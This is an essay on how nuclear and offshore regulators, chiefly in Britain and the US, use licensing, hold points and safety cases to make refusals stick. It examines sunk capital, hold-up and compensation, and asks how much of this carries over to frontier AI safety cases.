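# Why nuclear and offshore regulators can make refusals stick, and how much of their hold carries over to frontier AI

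## What nuclear and offshore regulators control, and what makes a refusal stick

Nuclear and offshore safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether a company may build and run a reactor or an oil platform, and on what terms. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has overseen nuclear sites since 2014. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, brought in comparable rules for offshore oil and gas installations in the 1990s. Both industries work under a permission regime, in which the law forbids an activity until the regulator consents to it. In most other workplaces, a business can start without the regulator's consent, but the law imposes duties on it and it can be prosecuted for breaking them.

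A refusal from a nuclear or offshore regulator can leave a finished plant idle, and the plant cannot be moved. But an AI model is a file that can cross a border as fast as someone can copy it. If the regulators' power comes from the plant's immobility, rules modeled on theirs will have little hold on AI. If it comes from licensing law, or from political pressure by people who live near the hazard, more of it could carry over. This section begins with Britain because it built its nuclear and offshore rules around the same document, the safety case, which AI researchers have since borrowed.

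### From first concrete to restart

A company needs a site license before it installs or operates a reactor on a British site. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) says installation begins with the first construction that affects nuclear safety, typically the first structural concrete. ONR grants the license only to an organization with the competence and resources to run the plant safely, on a suitable site. Before construction can start, the licensed company must also produce a safety report that justifies it and, where ONR so specifies, wait for a further permission.

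Every license carries 36 standard conditions, which give ONR six "primary" powers: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. ONR says it can use these powers to impose hold points, which are stages the licensee may not pass without ONR's written consent.

The Sizewell B power station in Suffolk has such a hold point every 18 months, when its single reactor shuts down for refueling and inspection. The latest shutdown began on 22 May 2026. According to ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026), inspectors from six specialisms examined the work, from the fuel to the sea defenses. A monitoring system had indicated a loose part in one of the steam generators. EDF, the operator, searched and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm. It argued that the reactor could still run within its existing safety case, and ONR accepted this.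 In July the project inspector recommended consent, which ONR gave. If ONR had not replied, the reactor would have had to stay off.

Permission to keep running can also expire. EDF had to shut Reactor 1 at Hartlepool by 30 December 2024 unless the regulator agreed to a longer run. EDF asked for 131 more days and got them (ONR, 2025). ONR can also attach limits to a permission. After scrutinizing EDF's reasoning about cracks in the graphite bricks of the reactor cores, it let two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland return to service, but only for a fixed output from each, roughly six months of running (ONR, 2021). ONR may also direct a licensee to halt a modification or experiment, and the licensee may not resume without consent. Under its *Licence condition handbook*, ONR may withdraw a consent that it has already given.

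The offshore regulator, HSE, exercises control through the safety case. Under 1992 regulations, it must formally accept an installation's safety case before the activity is lawful, as the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster explained (Cullen, 1996, *The Development of Safety Legislation*). Existing platforms had to comply too. HSE received 215 cases for existing installations and designs, and only one was late, by a day (Oil & Gas Journal, *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*). Operators then had until 30 November 1995 to hold an approved case for each installation or close it down (Knott, 1995, *Watching the world U.K. safety cases*). An HSE official wrote that they completed this work that November (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Any effect the threat of closure had therefore came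 before the deadline.

Cullen called the threat of removing a license a strong sanction but "a somewhat blunt instrument". He cited the 1967 report on the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem, which noted that revoking the license was then the only sanction for making operators follow safety procedures. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut down the whole operation may well do nothing. Hold points and six-month consents give ONR options between closure and doing nothing.

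### The safety case

A regulator needs something to accept or reject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use, and divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Hunterston B can illustrate these parts. The objective was that the operators could always shut the reactors down and keep them shut down. The argument had to establish that cracks in the graphite bricks would not stop the control rods from entering the core. The evidence was what EDF knew about the state of the bricks. The scope was a limited period of running, and the permission ended when that period did.

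British operators must show more than a low level of risk. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), by an Australian offshore safety official, describes the common requirement that operators identify the relevant risks and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators can take cost into account, but the greater the risk, the more they have to spend on reducing it.

The safety case originated in the nuclear industry. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. Parliament passed the *Nuclear Installations Act* that year, though the Act consolidated earlier ones and ONR traces nuclear licensing to the early 1960s. According to Wilkinson, the Act requires a license, and a standard condition of the license requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

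Chemical plants followed after two accidents. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people on the site and caused 53 recorded casualties beyond it, and a toxic release occurred at Seveso in Italy in 1976. British regulations of 1984 made manufacturers submit a safety case, but the regulator did not formally accept or reject it and could only keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information. The offshore industry had no such requirement when fires and explosions on Piper Alpha killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of the 106 recommendations from Cullen's inquiry, that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Cullen also wanted safety cases to require the regulator's formal acceptance, because of the particular hazards offshore.

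Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. One operator, while writing its own, discovered long runs of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the fault. But Wilkinson argues that the regulator is still needed, because operators prepare the case rigorously when they know that a competent and independent regulator will challenge it and may prohibit the activity. His evidence is that of a practitioner, however, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

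One example of a safety case that nobody seriously challenged is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had reviewed the loss, described in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without any input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon, with 40% of the risks still open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The officials had the job of approving the document, but none of them was prepared to reject it.

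### Four features of the regulated plant

A nuclear power station has four features that could each explain why its regulator's refusals stick, and they are easy to confuse because they occur together.

Sunk capital is money that the owner cannot get back by selling or moving what it bought. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that expected the new rules and built a second steel support structure near its platform, with a new accommodation module on top and a 70-meter bridge between the structure and the platform. The operator probably could not have sold the bridge for use anywhere else.

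A fixed site like Sizewell B can generate electricity only where it was built, whereas even an expensive drilling rig can move to another country's waters and keep its value.

The licensed operator is the one named company that may lawfully run the installation, and it is responsible for safety there. When Hunterston B passed from EDF into state ownership in 2026 for decommissioning, the company taking charge, Nuclear Restoration Services, needed its own site license even though the reactors stayed in place.

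Finally, the regulator's own government has a reason to back a refusal when an accident would cause harm near the installation, because it would have to face the victims, their families and their neighbors. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*).

### When a refusal sticks

A refusal sticks if the activity stops, it does not restart elsewhere, and no higher authority or court allows it again before the regulator's concerns are addressed. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the other two are met.

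Suppose HSE rejects the safety case for a rig. The owner may keep drilling and treat the fines as a cost of business, in which case the refusal has failed. Or the owner may obey HSE but tow the rig into another state's waters and drill there, which only moves the hazard. An idle reactor cannot be moved, but a court or a minister may still let it run with the same cracks in its bricks.

A refusal has served its purpose if the operator repairs the fault, or proves to the regulator that it is harmless, before restarting the plant. A refusal that sticks can still be a mistake. As Wilkinson observes, an operator who knows that the powers exist is more likely to act before the regulator has to use them, so a count of refusals will miss much of the regulators' influence.

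### The AI terms

Buhl and colleagues use "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier model is the trained program at the core of such a system. Engineers train the model instead of writing out its behavior by hand. They start with a very large network of adjustable numbers and run it on enormous quantities of text and other data, changing the numbers step by step to improve its output. The finished numbers are called weights and can be stored in a file. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the network has a trillion weights and the first stage of training takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

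Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both training and inference at this scale need specialized chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling to match. A reactor has to run where its owner built it, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model somewhere else. This is an important limit on comparing training to building a reactor and inference to running one. A developer may keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model over the internet, or it may publish them for anyone to download.

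### Why compare the two at all

AI researchers invited the comparison themselves. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and noted that two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already included versions of the idea in their policies. Safety cases appealed because each developer could argue for safety in the way that suited its system. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models.

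Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have borrowed enough from the older industries, where a safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning. Much of the AI work, they argue, only tries to justify releasing a finished model on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because the planes did not crash in testing. If AI safety cases share little with the originals except the name, the record of the nuclear and offshore industries does not support them.

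A separate objection is that a safety case constrains a developer only if its reader can reject it and make the rejection stick. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to inform "go/no go" decisions, which a regulator or the developer's own board might make. A board can say no, but then the company that loses money by the refusal is also the one deciding whether to refuse. AISI set out to be a hub for research on safety cases, and a research hub cannot forbid anyone to release a model.

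There are three competing views of a regulator's power to make a refusal stick in the nuclear and offshore industries. The first is that an owner who has sunk capital in a fixed place has nowhere better to take it, so the regulator can insist on its terms. The second is that the money already spent weakens the regulator, because governments hesitate to leave a finished plant idle. The third is that the power comes from the license, because the law allows only a named, accountable company to carry out the activity, whether or not the installation can move.

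## The case that immobile capital gives regulators their hold

Adam Smith thought that governments could tax land more easily than money because an owner cannot hide how much land he has or take it abroad. The owner of money can do both. If the tax became too heavy or the collector too inquisitive, Smith expected him to move his money to another country, ending the work it had paid for. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, set this passage beside others from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when political writers began to notice that some wealth could leave a country. Montesquieu welcomed this mobility because he thought it compelled princes to govern more wisely. A merchant could turn his fortune into a bill of exchange, a written order for payment, and send it across a border without trace.

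The economist Hirschman was less enthusiastic about mobile capital. He wrote that in his own day owners often moved capital abroad to escape a tax on the rich or a social reform, and that even the threat of doing so made reform harder and might stop it.

The view that immobile capital gives regulators their hold applies the same argument in reverse. If owners who can leave can block a government's demands, owners who cannot leave will have to meet them. A reactor is much more like land than like a bill of exchange because it cannot be moved.

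### Enforcement and bargaining

Smith's two reasons describe different powers. Enforcement is the power to stop an activity. A nuclear inspector knows where the reactor is, can walk in and can see whether it is running, and a power station without a grid connection cannot sell its electricity. Bargaining power is the power to make the owner accept expensive terms because every alternative would cost more. An operator who must choose between new safety valves and an idle platform will usually buy the valves.

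A regulator can have one of these powers without the other. A working drilling rig is as easy to see as a fixed platform, so a coastal state can enforce its orders against the rig, but the owner can tow it away to avoid a costly order. A workshop in a rented basement may never leave the city but still be hard to find.

When a regulator refuses permission, enforcement stops the activity, and the owner cannot restart it elsewhere because the installation cannot be moved. Bargaining power affects whether the owner then pays for the repair and seeks permission again or gives up, so a regulator that would accept permanent closure does not need it.

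### What an owner will pay

Economists developed the theory of bargaining over immobile assets for private contracts. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) defines specific assets as those worth much more inside a particular business relationship than outside it. Its example is Fisher Body, which in 1919 greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors and could not have switched that capacity to another carmaker quickly or cheaply.

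Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a printing press installed to serve a publisher who has agreed to pay its owner $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere. A second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

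Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the daily payment to just over $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day at the owner's expense. The owner will go on printing because nobody else will pay more. Without a second publisher, the payment could fall to about $2,500 before the owner would do as well by removing the press. This is called hold-up, in which one party uses the fact that the other's investment is sunk to impose terms the other would have rejected beforehand. Klein and colleagues find the same situation in the oil industry, where the owner of the only pipeline between a group of wells and a group of refineries holds both "hostage".

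A safety regulator decides whether anyone may buy the electricity or the oil, although it buys neither itself. The owner of a refused reactor is therefore in the same position as the press owner with no second publisher, because the refusal means the owner cannot sell the reactor's electricity to anyone.

The same reasoning gives the most an owner will spend to satisfy a regulator. Let K be the cost of building the plant and V the present value (the equivalent single sum today) of its future earnings after running costs. Let C be the present value of everything the regulator's demands will cost, including lost output. Let S be the outside value, what the owner could still get from the plant by selling it, moving it or using it under another government.

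Before building, the owner can walk away with nothing lost. It goes ahead only if V − C − K is at least zero, so the most it will accept is

C = V − K.

After building, K is gone whatever the owner decides. If it complies, it has V − C, and if it gives up, it has S. It complies as long as V − C is at least S, so the most it will accept is now

C = V − S.

The limit has risen by K − S, the sunk cost. As an invented example, suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build, will earn $12 billion and would fetch $1 billion if the owner gave it up. Before construction, the owner will accept demands costing up to $2 billion. Afterwards it will accept up to $11 billion, although it would then recover only $1 billion of the $10 billion it spent and would never have built the plant had it known. If an asset with the same cost and earnings could be moved, and was worth $9 billion elsewhere, the limit after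 building would be only $3 billion.

The limit also rises during construction. If the owner has spent half the $10 billion and could recover $0.5 billion by stopping, it must still spend $5 billion to finish, so it will accept demands costing up to 12 − 5 − 0.5, or $6.5 billion. An owner facing a new requirement at a late hold point therefore has much less choice than at the start. As the plant ages, the limit falls. When only $3 billion of earnings remain, it is $2 billion, and the owner will close the plant rather than pay a larger repair bill.

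Outside value can be negative, because closing a reactor early brings forward the cost of dismantling it. If this made S −$1 billion, the owner in the example would accept demands of up to $13 billion, more than the plant will ever earn.

These limits describe what an owner would bear, not what a safety regulator will demand, because the regulator does not keep the money the owner spends on safety equipment. The British test of what is reasonably practicable does not depend on how hard it would be for the owner to leave. Sunk capital matters when the risk justifies a demand whose cost falls between the two limits. If a justified repair costs $5 billion, the owner in the example will pay for it once the plant is built, but the owner of a movable asset will leave.

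The formula treats S the same whether it comes from scrap or from what a rig can earn in another country's waters. When the owner gives up, the hazard ends if the rig is scrapped, but goes with the rig if it is moved abroad.

### Sunk capital as security

Immobile capital can also make an owner's promises more believable. Williamson (1983) observed in *Credible Commitments* that credible promises and threats both appear mainly where investments are irreversible and specialized. A regulator has a reason to trust an owner with $10 billion in a plant that is worth $1 billion elsewhere, because the owner has so much to lose by cheating. Klein and colleagues compare such an investment to a collateral bond that the investor forfeits if it breaks its word.

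Klein and colleagues illustrate this with Tastee-Freeze, a chain of ice cream shops. The company required its shopkeepers to buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except one patented part, the feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. If a shopkeeper let quality slip, the company could end the contract and take back the feeder, leaving the rest of the equipment with little resale value. Klein and colleagues believe this was the purpose of the arrangement.

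None of that equipment was fixed in place, but a contract made it specific to one company. This complicates the case for immobility, because an asset's outside value depends on rules as well as on whether it can be moved. A license can limit a reactor's outside value as the feeder limited an ice cream machine's, and if enough countries required their own license, the same might happen to assets that can be moved. The rival account, which attributes regulators' hold to licensing law, covers how far this happens in practice.

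### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon made the best-known application of this reasoning to governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, sets out his model, in which the bargain between a government and a foreign company becomes obsolete over time. A country wants the company to develop a mine or an oil field. The company has the money and skill and could go to several other countries, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company builds, the government can hold its investment hostage. Over the years, profits flow abroad, local firms learn the trade and the original terms look increasingly like a bad deal. The government demands higher taxes or a larger share, and sometimes takes everything.

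*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count in which governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Rich countries changed terms as well. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil in several steps from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, after the companies had put their platforms in the water. Oil prices also rose steeply in those years, so the government was partly claiming a share of a larger V and cannot have relied on low outside values alone.

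Other figures in Thomas and Worrall's account fit poorly with the view that immobility decides the matter. The firms that governments took over from 1960 to 1976 represented only 4.4% of the foreign-owned stock in the countries concerned, by book value. Major expropriations stopped after 1978 and had not resumed by the time they wrote. Mines and oil fields were no easier to move in 1985 than in 1970, so immobility made expropriation possible throughout but cannot explain why it stopped. They suggest the reason may be that a glut of raw materials made mines less attractive to seize and that new contracts shared the risks differently.

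The model also conflates two reasons the government gains bargaining power. The company's capital is sunk, and the government needs the company less once local people can run the mine. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) bases its version of the argument on the government's growing independence. A company whose plant was sunk but whose engineers were irreplaceable would be in a much stronger position than the mining companies Vernon describes.

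Chile offers a rare comparison between two companies in the same industry with equally immobile assets. Eden and colleagues describe Theodore Moran's 1973 study of Kennecott and Anaconda, two American copper companies there. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, which won it nearly full compensation when the government nationalized it in 1971. Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing. Both companies lost their mines, as one would expect since they could not move them, but their compensation depended on politics. This fits Hirschman's expectation that capital owners who cannot leave will try to influence public opinion and policy through persuasion.

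Outside mining and oil, the bargain often did not become obsolete. In one study that Eden and colleagues describe, the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. Once the factories were running, the companies gained local suppliers and dealers who depended on them, which strengthened their position. Another study, by Stephen Kobrin, found little sign of obsolescence among manufacturers, especially in high technology. Eden and colleagues explain that these companies had smaller, more mobile investments and knowledge that was hard to copy, and could keep a government interested by bringing in new technology. They conclude that the bargaining framework is worth keeping, though bargains seldom become obsolete.

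Vernon's model therefore works well for plants that are expensive, fixed and technically stable, but poorly for businesses whose main asset is know-how that they keep improving. Like mines, nuclear and offshore installations are mostly of the first kind.

### What utility regulators have done

A public commission that regulates an electricity or telephone company is a closer parallel to a safety regulator than a host government is. It also deals with one fixed network over many years. In *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, Blackmon and Zeckhauser start from the same point about utilities that Vernon made about mines: once the company has made an irreversible investment, the regulator can appropriate it, for instance by setting prices too low for the company to recover its money.

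State commissions in the United States set the prices that most electric utilities may charge and decide which construction costs customers must repay. If a commission disallows a cost, the utility's shareholders bear it. In the 1980s, commissions disallowed costs on a large scale, many of them for nuclear plants that had gone far over budget. The plants were finished or nearly so, and the utilities could not move them to a state with a more generous commission.

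A disallowance may be a hold-up or a fair response to a badly managed project, and the two look alike from outside. To distinguish them, Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, examined the later investment of all the utilities under a given commission, including those that had not lost money in a disallowance. A commission known to seize sound investments should make every utility it regulates wary of investing, but punishing one company's waste gives well-run utilities no reason to hold back. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism.

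Their result concerns how the commissions used their power and does not cast doubt on the power itself. The commissions imposed heavy losses on owners who could not move their plants, and the losses stood, as one would expect when costs are sunk. But the owners kept their plants, so the episode shows the bargaining mechanism but does not include a refusal to let a plant run.

Britain's offshore rules come closer to testing the bargaining account where safety is at stake. Owners of existing platforms had little to gain by taking them elsewhere, and they complied with the demand for a safety case. But they also faced the threat of closure and a public that remembered Piper Alpha, so an owner with a movable platform might have complied too. The offshore record is consistent with the bargaining account but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

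### Investors see it coming

The main objection to this argument is that investors can do the same calculation. A company that expects the regulator to take everything up to V − S will either not spend K or insist on protection first, and that protection may take away the power that the sunk cost was supposed to give the regulator.

The theory predicts this. Thomas and Worrall point out that if the government and the company dealt with each other only once, the government would certainly seize the plant, and the company, knowing that, would never build it. Investment happens because governments want more of it later. In their model, the company underinvests at first and invests more as the relationship matures, while the government's returns come late enough that it always has something to lose by breaking the agreement. The government's restraint depends on both sides valuing their future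 dealings. When the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 for nationalizing the local distribution business of American oil companies, Sri Lanka went on to nationalize nearly all the rest, since it had already lost the aid.

Companies also protect themselves by how they build. Fisher Body refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines, where they would have been most useful to General Motors and least useful to anyone else. The two companies ended the dispute by merging in 1926. Imperial Oil canceled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When it resumed the project, it invested in six stages so that it still had money to withhold at each one. Thomas and Worrall quote Moran's finding that chemical companies also invested in stages, even where engineering and economics favored building all at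 once. In the example, a company that has spent a sixth of K gives its regulator roughly a sixth of the extra leverage.

A nuclear developer has less room for this. It can build reactors one after another, but half a reactor produces nothing.

Governments that want the investment can also limit their own power over it. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that even a regulator who cares only about consumers gains by committing to repay investors' capital. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to see what made such commitments believable. They found that many different regulatory procedures gave satisfactory results so long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. They concluded that long-term investment will not take place without that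 commitment, and that in some countries state ownership of the utility may be the only feasible alternative. Klein and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about private firms, which tend to merge when one could easily hold up the other.

However, Levy and Spiller found that commitment may require inflexible rules. Such rules make it harder to regulate safety. A telephone company may benefit from a price formula that officials cannot change for years, but a reactor regulator needs to be able to change its demands when inspectors find cracks in the graphite or an accident elsewhere reveals an unforeseen fault. Rules that stop a regulator from exploiting a trapped owner may well also stop it from acting on new knowledge.

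### Treaties and compensation

Foreign investors often look for protection beyond the host country's own law, such as a bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal explain why companies would want one. They argue that a poor country gains, up to a point, by letting a mining company keep a larger share of the proceeds, because the company then invests more. The share that is best for the country falls as it develops and needs the company less. An agreement that suits both sides today will therefore seem too generous to the government later, and the company knows this when it signs. A treaty solves this problem by restricting the government's ability to change the terms. So do "stability agreements", contracts that are extremely hard to revise.

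The reason a government would accept such limits is less obvious. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal suggest that a few poor countries may sign and tip all the others into signing, leaving every country worse off than if none had signed. Without a treaty, they add, the company has an incentive to influence the country's politics by whatever means it can.

Treaties do not remove the power completely. Thomas and Worrall note that the International Centre for the Settlement of Investment Disputes issues legally binding judgments but cannot make a host country pay more compensation than it is willing to.

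If the owner receives a payment, D, for closing the plant instead of accepting the regulator's terms, giving up is worth S + D, and the most the owner will accept falls to V − S − D. In the running example, a payment of $5 billion lowers the limit from $11 billion to $6 billion. A payment of $9 billion, the entire sunk cost, lowers it to $2 billion, its level before construction began, so full compensation cancels the bargaining power that immobility creates.

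The safety regulator loses its hold if the owner can collect the payment after refusing to repair a dangerous fault. But if the payment is due only when the state shuts a plant that meets the rules, an owner who refuses a justified demand gets nothing, so the regulator can still demand repairs up to the original limit.

The German nuclear phase-out is the largest recent case of the second sort. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power by the end of 2022. The utilities sued. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the phase-out was lawful but required partial compensation, according to NEI Magazine. On 5 March 2021 the government announced a settlement with four companies. AFP's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear exit* (2021) gives the total as €2.428 billion. The Independent reported that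 Sweden's Vattenfall would receive €1.425 billion, and DW put the German companies' shares at €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra. The money covered electricity that the plants would no longer generate and investments that the decision had made worthless.

In return, the companies agreed to drop all their legal actions over the phase-out, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. They did not get their reactors back, and Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* quotes the ministries' statement that the agreement had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out". The last three reactors ran slightly past the deadline, until April 2023, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

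Germany's reactors could not be moved, so closing them ended the activity, and RWE could not run the same plants across the border. But the owners could still go to court, and the court made the government compensate them for part of what it had taken. The decision to close the plants was political and applied whether or not inspectors had found anything wrong with them, so the case does not show that an owner refused permission on safety grounds would be compensated.

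The German public paid €2.4 billion when its government closed sound nuclear plants, even though the government had the legal right to close them. Any government that expects such a bill has a reason to hesitate before closing another.

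## The case that money already spent ties the regulator's hands

In 1954, while Congress was writing the law that opened nuclear power to private companies, Senator Hubert Humphrey feared that a company would easily get a construction permit and spend heavily on a reactor. He thought officials would then feel obliged to let it run so that the money was not wasted. Industry witnesses had the opposite worry, that a company might pay for a reactor and then fail to get permission to operate it, and they told Congress that this prospect would put investors off.

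The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) recounts two complaints about the licensing procedure, in which a company got a permit to build a reactor, built it, and then asked for a license to operate it. The industry feared that once a company had spent its money, the regulator could demand concessions before granting the license. Humphrey thought the money already spent would instead put pressure on the government to grant it. Congress kept the procedure despite both complaints.

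### The breeder reactor on Lake Erie

The Power Reactor Development Company, successor to a project whose representative had complained to Congress in 1954, was the first company to face a challenge under this procedure. In January 1956 it applied to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, to build a plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The reactor was a breeder, designed to make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium.

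The Commission's outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote a report that the Court later called "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety. In August 1956 the Commission issued a provisional construction permit anyway, without a public hearing. The company could build the reactor but could not run it until a final hazards report gave reasonable assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public.

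Three labor unions objected to the permit, but after hearings that lasted much of 1957, the Commission kept it in force. The Commission said it knew enough to have reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, and that it would apply a stricter test to the finished plant. An appeals court disagreed in 1960, ruling that the Commission had to make the same definitive safety finding before construction as before operation.

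The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Commission could leave the definitive finding until later. He reasoned that reactors were changing fast and that engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked unsolvable at the start. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy had also known of the practice for years and had never proposed changing it.

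Brennan then wrote that the unions were in effect arguing that nobody could count on the Commission to ignore an "enormous investment" when it made its final decision. He answered that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive a license. He also listed the remaining checks. The Advisory Committee would publish a report, the unions could demand a hearing and go to court, and even a licensed reactor would have to approach full power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

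Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He read the law as requiring the safety finding before construction. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", partly because the owner would want to save its money and partly because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

Brennan and Douglas could both be right, because Brennan described what the law allowed the commissioners to consider and Douglas described what they would want. A court can check that evidence supports a finding of "reasonable assurance", but when the evidence is mixed, it cannot tell whether a commissioner gave the company the benefit of the doubt because of the money already spent. The Commission later licensed the plant, which became known as Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some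 of the fuel melted. The accident does not prove Douglas right, since commissioners who did not care about the investment might have missed the fault too.

### Who wants a finished plant to run

The owner has the most obvious interest. Once the hypothetical $10 billion plant is built, the owner would spend up to $11 billion either on satisfying the regulator or on lawyers, lobbyists and appeals to avoid having to. It will choose whichever is cheaper and more likely to work.

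Sunk cost therefore helps the regulator most when the fault is easy to repair. But the owner of a finished reactor near Detroit can't move it. If the regulator decides after construction that the site was a mistake, it must either keep the plant closed or accept the site, and the owner's only hope of running the plant is to fight a closure.

The regulator has its own reasons to hesitate. If it refuses, the public sees an idle plant but not any accident the refusal prevented, and officials have to explain why they let the company start building. If it allows a plant with a small chance of a serious accident, probably nothing will happen while the same officials are in charge.

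Customers and grid operators need the electricity, especially when supplies are short, as when Germany let its last three reactors run past their closing date. Politicians hear from these groups. They also hear from opponents, such as the unions in 1956, but many of a plant's neighbors may work there or depend on the taxes it pays.

Some of this influence is proper, because Britain's "reasonably practicable" test allows for cost. Thickening a wall costs little at the design stage but a great deal after the concrete has set. An inspector who applies the test correctly may therefore demand less of a finished plant than of a planned one with the same weakness, even though the money already spent plays no part in the calculation.

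### Deciding before the money is spent

The obvious remedy is to argue about safety before the company has spent much money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in the United States in 1975, still offers the two-step procedure, but a company can apply for a combined license instead. The NRC then approves construction and operation together, before the company builds the parts of the plant that matter most for safety. The license fixes the design and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. When the plant is finished, the NRC has to decide only whether the company built it as described, so most of the argument about the design takes place while a refusal would still cost the company little.

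An early decision gives up the advantage that Brennan saw in waiting. Companies learn things during construction, and a company with a combined license needs the NRC's permission to depart from certain parts of the approved design. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia built two large reactors under such a license. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC now thinks that some of the changes that needed its approval there "may not have been important to safety".

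Early decisions also constrain the regulator. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to raise the threshold for ordering design changes after construction has begun. That would make projects more predictable for their owners but could make it harder for the NRC to act on what it learns during construction.

Britain divides the decision into more stages. A reactor designer can ask the regulator to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. The site license follows, then hold points, where work can't continue without the regulator's consent. The company needs the early consents when it has spent money on design and site preparation but not yet on most of the plant. The late ones still come after it has spent most of the money, but they let the regulator act on one fault without condemning the whole plant.

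Both systems work only if companies wait for the decision before they spend heavily, and the United States is relaxing that requirement. In August 2025 the NRC staff interpreted the rules to give developers more freedom to start large projects before a full licensing decision. The July 2026 proposal would go further. A company could start building the parts that are not significant for safety as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Those parts may still be expensive.

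The NRC has proposed something similar for many facilities that handle nuclear materials. Power Magazine (2026) reported that building before approval would no longer be a reason in itself to deny a license, provided the applicant proceeds at its own risk. Uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing plants would remain under the current rule. Brennan accepted the same "at its own risk" assurance in 1961. It means the applicant loses the money if the NRC refuses, but it does not make it easier for the agency to refuse.

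### Changing the regulator

An owner can also escape a refusal without moving anything if a higher authority changes the regulator's rules or gives the decision to another agency. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed several executive orders that did both, though neither change targeted a particular refusal.

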